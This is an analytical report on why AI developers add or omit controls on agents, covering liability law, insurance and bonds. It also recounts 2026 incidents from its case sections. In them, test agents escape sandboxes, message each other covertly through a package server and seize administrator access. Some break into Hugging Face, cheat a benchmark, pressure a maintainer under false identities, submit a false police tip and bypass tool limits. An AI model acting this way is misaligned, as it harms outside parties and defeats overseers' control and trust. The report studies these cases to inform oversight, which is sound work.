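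Incident records can also exaggerate harm. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental economic organisation's incident database, says the deletion led to "permanent data loss". An AI system wrote that text, and Lemkin had in fact recovered the data. A researcher who used the entry to estimate losses would overstate the harm and therefore the value of the missing control.

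A fairer sample would start with releases instead of accidents. For example, researchers could follow the 30 products in the AI Agent Index for a year and record every new control and incident. That would capture uneventful releases, but it would miss the agents that developers hold back, unless the companies shared their internal launch plans.

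## Case reports from AI companies' own tests and internal use

Developers also run agents internally, to test new models or do the company's own work. A test wouldn't normally count as deployment, because it isn't meant to have real effects. But in 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, acted on systems belonging to people uninvolved in the tests.

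### How an OpenAI test reached Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, although they could download software packages from an internal server. While looking for answers to the test questions, they got past this isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of this activity came from a research model that only a few of its staff used and that it never planned to release.

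OpenAI's staff had three earlier opportunities to intervene. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through the package server and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

The second came on June 27, when a security tool flagged unusual network activity. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach further into the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before.

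The third followed an outage late on July 4, when heavy use by the agents made the server fail. The next day, investigators found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, closed the flaw it had found and revoked the login the agents shared. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

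Between July 11 and 13, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, about eight weeks after the first sighting.

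### Losses at Hugging Face and at OpenAI

The agents' actions harmed people and companies other than the developer. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing system. They took credentials, four private code repositories and some private data, including a file from a user's account. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and replace credentials. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and misused an account on another company's storage platform.

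OpenAI lost the package server for about a day in July. Agents later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, so the company had to rebuild the cluster, a database and storage. By July 25 it had completely stopped training and using the research model and models derived from it. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

The larger cost to OpenAI came from its response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe these changes:

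- **Training:** OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. On August 26 its largest planned run was still on hold.
- **Isolation:** High-risk code from models must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls.
- **Internet access:** High-risk work can no longer reach the internet directly or through another system, apart from a controlled service for specific tasks.
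- **Monitoring:** OpenAI is spending more computing on models that read an agent's written reasoning and flag danger. This monitoring is now compulsory for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- **Stopping:** After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI says the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no figure, and it made the changes partly because of the abilities of its next model, Astra. But delaying a frontier training run is expensive, so OpenAI's costs may well have exceeded Hugging Face's. That would be evidence against the view that outsiders bear nearly all the harm when a developer takes risks.

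### Incentives, communication and a misjudged danger

Poor communication was part of the problem. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' message exchange or understand why it mattered, even though one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had seen it in June. If they had known, they might have realised that the agents had repeatedly found ways around the isolation and that repairing one server might not be enough.

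The staff who made the decision on June 27 seem to have underestimated the danger. Poor communication doesn't explain their decision, because they had already identified the messages. The people who restarted the tests on July 7 also seem to have underestimated the danger. They knew that agents had seized an internal server but thought the repairs were sufficient. OpenAI says that its controls at the time balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat.

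The evidence for a commercial incentive to continue is circumstantial. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so stopping one could delay a launch. The company restarted the tests two days after discovering the compromise. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or anyone worrying about the cost of stopping, but it wrote the accounts itself and is still reviewing the working practices behind the decisions.

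*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is of limited use for understanding motives. It reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They studied the agents' behaviour from June 26 to July 13, which excludes both the late-May sighting and the July 19 alert. An investigation of incentives would need to cover those dates and draw on the staff's messages, schedules and reasons for each decision.

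Their findings suggest that OpenAI would have lost less by stopping than it might have thought. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and that agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. OpenAI would have learned little about the ability it wanted to measure from agents that cheated, so anyone who knew about the cheating would have had little scientific reason to let the run continue.

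A developer's estimate of the danger can matter more than whether it counts harm to outsiders. In an invented example, stopping the tests for a full security review costs $2m and prevents a possible break-in that would cost the developer $100m and outsiders $50m. A developer that ignores outsiders should stop if it thinks the chance of a break-in is above 2%, while one that counts everyone's losses should stop above about 1.3%. If the staff believe the chance is 0.1%, they will continue in either case.

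The result depends on how the losses are divided. If the developer bore $10m of the same $150m, it would stop only above 20%, and its indifference to outsiders would matter much more. The example also assumes that the review works. OpenAI interrupted its tests between July 5 and 7, but the repairs left other flaws unfixed.

The employee on call may have different incentives from the company. Stopping an important test causes an immediate setback that colleagues will notice, while preventing a break-in earns little credit. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a pause the default after the most severe alerts, so an employee no longer has to prove that the danger justifies one.

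### A similar misjudgement at a public institute

AISI made a similar mistake, even though it has no products to sell and no commercial rivals. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
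|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure of nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

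The sandbox worked in that no agent broke into AISI's other systems. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

OpenAI might have made the same error even without commercial pressure. But AISI also has an incentive to get realistic results, and any harm from the open connection would have fallen mostly on other people. The comparison weakens the argument that competition caused the failure at OpenAI, but provides much less evidence about whether the failure happened partly because others would bear most of the harm.

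AISI reacted faster to its first alert than OpenAI had. The unauthorised activity began on July 25, security staff noticed it on July 28, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI had let its run continue after the June 27 alert. AISI's lack of a commercial motive could explain the difference, but so could OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident a week earlier, which gave AISI's staff a recent example of what a strange alert might mean.

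AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, whereas its earlier security tools detected the traffic only afterwards.

### Anthropic's mistaken connections

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during its own cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access.

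The failure of communication is clearer here than at OpenAI, because nobody seems to have knowingly accepted the risk. Checking the connection before each test would probably have cost very little, so the expense of controls does little to explain the mistake. Stronger incentives might still have made Anthropic or its partner check more carefully.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, in which a pre-release Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system in January 2026. The company did not identify the incident until August. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 test records but missed a set from tests that turned out to have internet access. Staff found the missing records while preparing material for an outside review by METR.

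The models' mistaken belief that the targets were simulated may not fully explain their behaviour. When Anthropic altered one record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. A developer that relies on its model to notice a bad connection could therefore find that the model notices it and continues anyway.

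Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests and found several badly configured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, though the models compromised nothing outside the sandboxes.

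### The October disclosure and the false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reported a broader set of incidents. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data without paying the required fee or having the required permission, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents and said they had "minimal real-world impact".

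The best-known case occurred on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page didn't contain one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

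Requiring permission to submit any form would have stopped the tip whatever the instructions said, but it would also have stopped harmless tasks such as searching a library catalogue, making the test less useful. Requiring it only for forms addressed to public authorities would have interrupted fewer tasks, but Anthropic would first have had to anticipate the problem.

Police said the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took longer than that to notify the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says they learned of the tip on the Wednesday before the disclosure, 81 days after it was submitted on July 18.

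The tip did no damage to Anthropic's computers and brought no complaint from a customer, so little would have drawn attention to it. At OpenAI, the alerts came from unusual network activity, a failed server and suspicious use of credentials, all inside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't itself trigger an alert. A developer may therefore detect harm to itself sooner than harm to others, even if it cares about both, because it mainly monitors its own systems. In the invented single-developer example, such a developer would underestimate accident losses even before deciding what share of them to count.

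Even so, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also says the cut-off will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. The cut-off prevents Anthropic from directly testing how a model behaves on live websites, so it may have to build realistic copies or wait.

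The suspension is evidence that a developer will sometimes broadly restrict its own work after harm mainly to outsiders. It came 71 days after the July disclosure, possibly because the earlier incidents seemed to come from one badly connected environment. In the police case, the model was using the web as Anthropic had intended, so a check for unexpected connections would not have caught it. Anthropic may have had motives besides concern for the people affected, since it had also briefed the White House and notified each government agency whose site was involved.

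### Why tests may get weaker controls than products

Some controls have to be off during a test of dangerous abilities. For example, a filter that blocks requests to attack a computer system would stop ExploitGym from measuring whether the model can carry out such an attack. This reason applies less well to the other controls that OpenAI left out.

| Control | Where OpenAI already used it | In the ExploitGym runs | Likely effect on the test |
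|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous cybersecurity tasks | Customer products | Off | Would block the task |
| Detailed instructions to stay within bounds | Codex | Shorter, generic instructions | Probably small |
| Automated review | Codex, as a recommended mode | Absent | Small if it allowed attacks on the intended target |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | Many training runs and most internal coding | Absent | Little or none |

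OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the missing controls mattered. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce a model's tendency to compromise systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. The automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

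That last estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, which didn't happen on June 27.

The developer has less commercial reason to add these controls to a private test than to a product. Automated review won customers such as Nuro, which wanted agents to work alone overnight. Customers don't buy ExploitGym runs, so controls on them bring in no sales and may use computing that researchers want for something else. A company may also trust its own staff more than it trusts the public, as Kwon and Casper observed of internal systems generally, but that trust gives little protection when agents run for days without a person directing them.

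Strong containment can also make other safeguards seem unnecessary. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and relied on it for safety in tests that had fewer other safeguards. Once the agents found a way out, OpenAI had fewer chances to stop them because instructions, review and monitoring were missing. Researchers usually get the most capable models first, so relying on a sandbox this way can expose it to abilities that nobody has measured yet.

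A developer has a stronger incentive to protect its internal work because it bears more of the losses itself. This probably helps explain why OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents, which worked on code it cared about. The ExploitGym agents were supposed to be cut off from anything valuable, so the expected loss must have looked small, but that depended on the isolation holding.

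### Why these cases can't give a rate

The published figures for how often agents misbehave differ by a factor of nearly ten million. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million records from tests, training and other work, and found its four known incidents but nothing else as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million.

Neither figure is a good estimate for agents in general. AISI gave capable models a hard hacking task, an open connection and no cyber filters. Its 10 cases weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Anthropic's search included many records in which the model may have had no way to reach an outside system. It counted only serious cases, and it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that a simpler scan had flagged.

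Difficult or impossible tasks also raise the rate. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to appear there as any other task. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. Removing broken tasks may therefore be one of the cheapest controls, although a developer can't always distinguish an impossible task from one that a better model could solve.

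Ordinary agents have clearer instructions and more safeguards, so a rate from these tests would probably overstate the danger to customers. But the problem also occurs outside hacking tests. The false police tip came from a small model doing everyday web tasks.

The number of known incidents also depends on detection and disclosure. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A smaller company might have missed the attack or never learned who was behind it. OpenAI disclosed six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune. A developer that publishes nothing may have had fewer incidents or may not have searched its records.

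The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 documented cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The Hugging Face incident was therefore not unique, but without a total number of runs, the count doesn't show how common such incidents are. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To estimate a rate, those researchers would also need records of runs without incidents, including which controls were on and what the agents could access.

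## Law, insurance and buyers' demands

In the invented example from the single-developer models, the company waits for its sandbox before releasing only if it bears more than 54% of the accident loss. Courts, insurers and customers can change that share, and a regulator can require the sandbox whatever the share is. Most of these pressures come after someone has been harmed, so they affect the decision to release only if the developer expects them.

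### Product liability in the European Union

The EU adopted its product liability rules in 1985 and last revised them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software as a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that anyone who commercially supplies an app or AI tool will be liable without fault, as the maker of a kettle already is. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

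The directive imposes liability after harm occurs and doesn't require a sandbox or an approval step. A developer can also be liable after release for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, for as long as it controls the software. This gives developers a reason to add controls to software they have already released, as well as to build them in early.

The directive's main limit is that it covers only some kinds of loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people but not for money they lose. The directive also covers private property and the destruction of data that people don't use for work. If the coding agent wiped the online shop's database, the shop could not claim because it is a business. Customers whose details leaked would probably have to rely on data protection law, since a leak doesn't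 destroy the data.

Consumer agents are more exposed to liability claims. In tests, Anthropic's Chrome agent deleted a user's emails and OpenAI's Operator set a medication reminder for the wrong date. Similar mistakes in real use could lead to claims if they destroyed private data or injured someone. The directive therefore adds most to the incentive to control consumer agents, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already given more protection, and least to the incentive to control the coding agents they sell to programmers.

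Even so, a law that covers only part of the loss can do a lot of good. Suppose a developer in the invented example bears 5% of the loss and so never adds the sandbox. If the law raised that share to 15%, the developer would add the sandbox after deployment, and the total cost to society would fall from $80m to $23.5m. Raising the share above 54% would make the developer delay deployment until the sandbox was ready, but that would save society only another $8.5m.

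The directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late. Austria finished consulting on its draft on November 12, but Januschewsky found that, five days before the deadline, no government bill had reached parliament. Until a country changes its law, people there generally have to sue private companies under the old rules.

The Commission withdrew a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by a company's negligence, including some losses that product liability does not cover. In October 2026 the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagreed over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Harm can also occur during testing, before any product is on sale, as it did in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Jahangir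 (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for such harm.

### The AI Act and California's two laws

The EU's AI Act requires a specific control, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the developer to design these systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. The person must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which is closely related to approval fatigue. The developer must meet these requirements before release, regardless of what share of any loss it would bear. They don't normally apply to a general coding agent.

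Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum detection rate. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a product could have an approval step and still provide little oversight. A regulator would have to test how people use the step, not just check that it exists.

The EU AI Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for most duties on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A developer that expected the postponement had a reason to delay its compliance work.

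California's SB 53 and AB 316 both took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It covers internal use, as Kwon and Casper noted, but leaves the choice of controls to the developer. Because it holds developers to their own plans, it also gives them a reason to promise less. Fines can reach $1m per violation, which is one week's profit in the invented example, but a large developer may care more about bad publicity.

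AB 316 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the developer can still blame someone else. For example, AB 316 still allows arguments like Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage, that an engineer had overly broad permissions. It also doesn't stop a developer from using approval prompts to shift blame to users.

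| Law | Does it reach agents? | Internal use? | Third parties' losses? | Specific control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Yes, as software | Unclear, especially for tests | Injury, and some private property and data | No |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Only in high-risk uses | Disputed | No compensation under this duty | Yes, before release |
| SB 53 | Yes, if they use a covered model | Yes | No compensation; fines go to the state | No |
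| AB 316 | Yes | Yes, if someone sues over harm | Yes, if the claim succeeds | No |

There is little evidence yet that any of these laws has led a developer to add a control to an agent. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study that found a 978% rise in AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025. But most of the cases concern issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they give developers little reason to spend money on a sandbox.

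### When the loss is larger than the company

Liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose the developer in the invented example is liable for the whole $1,000m accident but has only $200m. It can lose at most 20% of the total, so it deploys first and adds the sandbox later instead of waiting. With $50m, it can lose only 5%, so it never adds the sandbox. Full liability would make it wait only if it had more than about $540m.

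Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether the leading AI companies would be bankrupted by a bill of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Many smaller companies could not, such as Cohere, which had annualised revenue of about $100m, and Mistral, which had about $30m.

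OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Both were losing money, and much of their value lay in their staff and software, which creditors can't easily sell. Either might have raised the $20bn from investors, but investors might have pulled out after such a disaster. Trout's answer is therefore reassuring about the largest technology companies, but much less so about these two, which developed most of the agents discussed so far.

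Trout also doubts that ability to pay is the main problem. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20bn in cash at all times, because they believe the winner of the race will gain so much. On this view, competition, overconfidence and the fact that rivals benefit from a company's safety research all weaken precautions more than limited ability to pay does. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), but the conclusion contradicts Trout's earlier work and removes one of the usual arguments for compulsory insurance.

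The $20bn test is limited because Trout based the figure on what insurers could cover, and a catastrophe might cost far more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates that, in a race between two developers, liability prevents reckless deployment only if it equals their combined losses from a disaster. No company could pay that much after a large enough disaster, and no court would be left to enforce payment after an existential one.

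There is more direct evidence that a leading developer can pay for smaller accidents. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5bn settlement from its own funds. That is more than the total damage in the invented example.

### What insurers exclude

Insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to contain its agents. Suppose a developer bears 60% of the loss and would therefore delay deployment until its sandbox is ready. If it buys a policy that covers its whole share at a fixed premium, the sandbox no longer saves it money, so it never builds one. This loss of care after passing a risk to someone else is called moral hazard. If the premium instead falls by $48m a year once the sandbox is in place (60% of the $80m the sandbox saves overall), the developer again has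 a reason to wait.

An insurer can base its price on a company's controls only if it can tell which companies have good ones. According to CSIS, the most basic obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers often can't see which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether the controls it describes exist. Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from coverage altogether.

More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied to exclude AI from their policies in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants and says the first exclusions took effect in January. Insurers with approval don't have to use the exclusions, and Insurance Journal reported that as of July nobody knew how many would, partly because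 a strict exclusion could drive customers to a competitor.

Many of the applications use standard wording from ISO, which drafts policy terms for insurers. One of its three exclusions removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work. A separate exclusion by the insurer Berkley is broader, and applies to almost any use or development of AI and even to a company's own procedures for managing it.

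These exclusions move costs back to the policyholder. That removes the moral hazard for developers that can afford to pay, so they have more reason to be careful, but victims may go without compensation when a developer can't pay. A blanket exclusion also doesn't reward good controls, since a company with an excellent sandbox loses the same cover as a company with none.

The insurers don't seem to be reacting to large losses from agents. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, reported "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The exclusions are therefore better evidence that insurers find the risk hard to price than that agents are causing expensive accidents.

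Cyber insurance, which covers losses such as stolen data and interrupted business, is more relevant to coding agents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policy wording rather than excluding AI. The difficult cases involve agents that misuse access they legitimately have. For example, a company might let an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose private data. Many policies are written for incidents involving a hacker or unauthorised access, and this incident may involve neither.

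That uncertainty gives the deployer a reason to limit the agent's permissions. It gives the developer an incentive only if deployers then prefer agents that are easier to restrict.

### Insurance that requires controls

A few insurers ask about controls or require them. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern AI before offering cover. AIUC ties insurance to a standard called AIUC-1, whose 51 requirements include sandboxed execution and human oversight. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that outside testers must attack a certified agent every quarter. In return, customers who use the agent get insurance through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

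In August 2026, Lovable, whose agent builds apps for people who mostly can't program, became the first coding platform to earn the certificate. This is the clearest link in this field so far between insurance and controls. But Lovable already had customers, so the certificate didn't delay its original release. It is also unclear whether Lovable added controls to qualify or just documented existing ones.

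The startup Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This would solve much of the information problem, because the insurer would see what the agents do. It would also give the insurer a direct interest in how well the blocking works. But Harbor has raised only $10m, so it would need backing from a larger insurer to cover a serious accident.

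Specialist AI policies are small. CSIS puts their limits at $25m to $50m per customer, at most 5% of the cost of the accident in the invented example. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300m of cover. An insurer with so little at stake has limited reason to check a developer's sandbox thoroughly. Its requirements could still have a large effect if customers refused to buy an agent without the certificate.

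Insurers could also reward the wrong control if they lower prices for any agent with human approval, because users often ignore that step. The broker Lockton warns that underwriting and pricing may change as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

Insurance has improved safety in other industries. American fire insurers founded the association behind many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers funded the crash tests that influenced vehicle design. Cyber insurers' questionnaires became a standard checklist for computer security, but after about 20 years the market still had no reliable way to verify the answers. AI agents change much faster than buildings do, so cyber insurance is probably the better guide to how insurance would affect them.

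### A deposit before deployment

A deposit avoids the problem of a company that can't pay, because it hands over the money before anything goes wrong. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose one as part of a larger system for approving agents:

1. An outside body sets a limit on what the agent may do, and the company running the agent deposits a sum of money, called a bond.
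2. People whom the agent affects contribute units of a special currency for or against it. The formula favours the number of people over the size of their contributions, so five supporters who give four units each outweigh one opponent who gives 36.
3. If support is high enough, the company receives a licence for a fixed amount of computing. The chips stop the agent when the licence runs out.
4. Technical records show whether the agent stayed in its sandbox and used only approved tools. A separate process, with a right of appeal, decides whether it caused harm.
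5. If it did, the company loses the bond, and the money goes to the opponents who suffered the harm.

Suppose the developer in the invented example would otherwise bear none of the loss from an accident. A $100m bond would make it bear 10% of a $1,000m loss, which is enough for it to retrofit the sandbox instead of never adding it. Making the developer wait for the sandbox before deploying would take a bond of about $540m, ignoring the cost of tying up the money. If that cost is 5% a year, the larger bond would cost $27m a year, more than half the agent's annual profit of $52m. A large bond could therefore keep small companies out of the market, including careful ones.

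The proposal's main weakness is the judgement in the fourth step. Hardware can prove that an agent ran inside a sandbox, but not that it did no harm. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs a trusted auditor or something like a court, and works best where harm, such as a power cut, is easy to establish. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, for which they want a strict safety limit instead. That also excludes some ordinary accidents with agents, such as a database leak, because they can't be undone.

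Another problem is that only people who opposed the agent beforehand can receive money from the bond. The shop's customers would probably never have heard of the coding agent, so they would get nothing. The bond would still give the developer a reason to be careful, but it would not compensate the third parties who most need the money.

### Capped liability inside approved limits

Chandra and colleagues combine the bond with a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that follow set rules. The company can lose no more than the bond if the agent stays within its approved limits, but its liability is unlimited if the agent goes outside them. This is meant to give companies a reason to join the system voluntarily.

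Suppose the approved limits require a sandbox, the bond is $100m, and a developer outside the limits pays for the whole $1,000m accident. Over a year of use, the developer's costs are:

| | Full liability, no safe harbour | With the safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Delay release for the sandbox | $35m | $17m |
| Release now, then retrofit | $43.5m | $29.6m |
| Never add the sandbox | $100m | $100m |

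These figures include the 2% chance of an accident that remains even with the sandbox. The safe harbour increases the advantage of waiting over retrofitting from $8.5m to $12.6m, because the cap protects the developer only once the sandbox is ready.

The cap also weakens the developer's reason to do more than the rules require. With the sandbox, society still expects to lose $20m a year, but the developer expects to pay only $2m of it. Suppose another control costing $5m a year would halve the remaining risk. It would save society $10m a year but the developer only $1m, so the developer would leave it out. How well the safe harbour works therefore depends on the approved limits, which someone would have to keep updating as agents improved.

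A liability cap attracts only companies that expect to pay more without it. If courts made developers outside the limits pay 30% of the loss, releasing at once and retrofitting controls later would cost a developer about $13.5m, compared with $17m for waiting, so it would release at once. A safe harbour is therefore a weak incentive in a legal system that seldom holds developers responsible. Neither proposal has been tested with agents, so these calculations show only what the proposals might do.

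### What business buyers ask for

A large customer can act earlier than a court by refusing to buy an agent until it has the control the customer wants. A developer whose agent lacks a sandbox, for example, then loses sales immediately. If the lost sales are large enough, even a developer that bears none of the accident loss has a reason to delay deployment until the sandbox is ready.

Buyers seem to want proof that someone has checked the product. CSIS says business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant insurance. Lovable aimed its certificate at companies' purchasing departments, which suggests it expected safety concerns to block sales. The AI Agent Index found many more agents with recognised certificates than with published safety tests, which is consistent with this demand.

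Most contracts are private, so it is hard to find out whether buyers demand particular controls. Product settings offer some indirect evidence. Claude Code defaults to manual approval for accounts configured for American health privacy law, and it has a company-wide approval setting. These settings suggest that large customers, or the laws they must follow, have influenced what Anthropic offers, but neither shows that a customer made Anthropic add a control before release.

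Contracts often move costs away from developers. CSIS notes that AI suppliers limit their liability, which leaves the remaining risk with the companies that use their products. Suppose a shop pays $10,000 a year for its coding agent, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the agent causes $1m of damage, the shop can recover at most 1% of it from the developer. Deployers can also pass the risk on to their own customers. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client.

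A buyer that accepts a limit on the developer's liability will pay for most accidents, so it has more reason to inspect the agent's controls. A bank may have the staff to do that, but a small shop probably doesn't. Even a careful buyer will mainly protect itself. It will ask for a sandbox that protects its own database, but may think less about harm the agent could do to third parties.

### Lessons from software patches

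Agents are too new for there to be evidence of how their developers respond to long-term legal pressure, but there is a longer record of how software companies respond to security flaws. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that public disclosure of a flaw made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If the chance of a patch rose from 2% to 5% a day, for example, the average wait would fall from 50 days to 20. Companies also patched more serious flaws faster.

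Disclosure gives the company two reasons to patch faster. Customers learn about the flaw and may complain or leave, and attackers learn about it too, which makes each day without a patch more dangerous. Some of the faster patching may therefore prevent harm that the disclosure itself made more likely.

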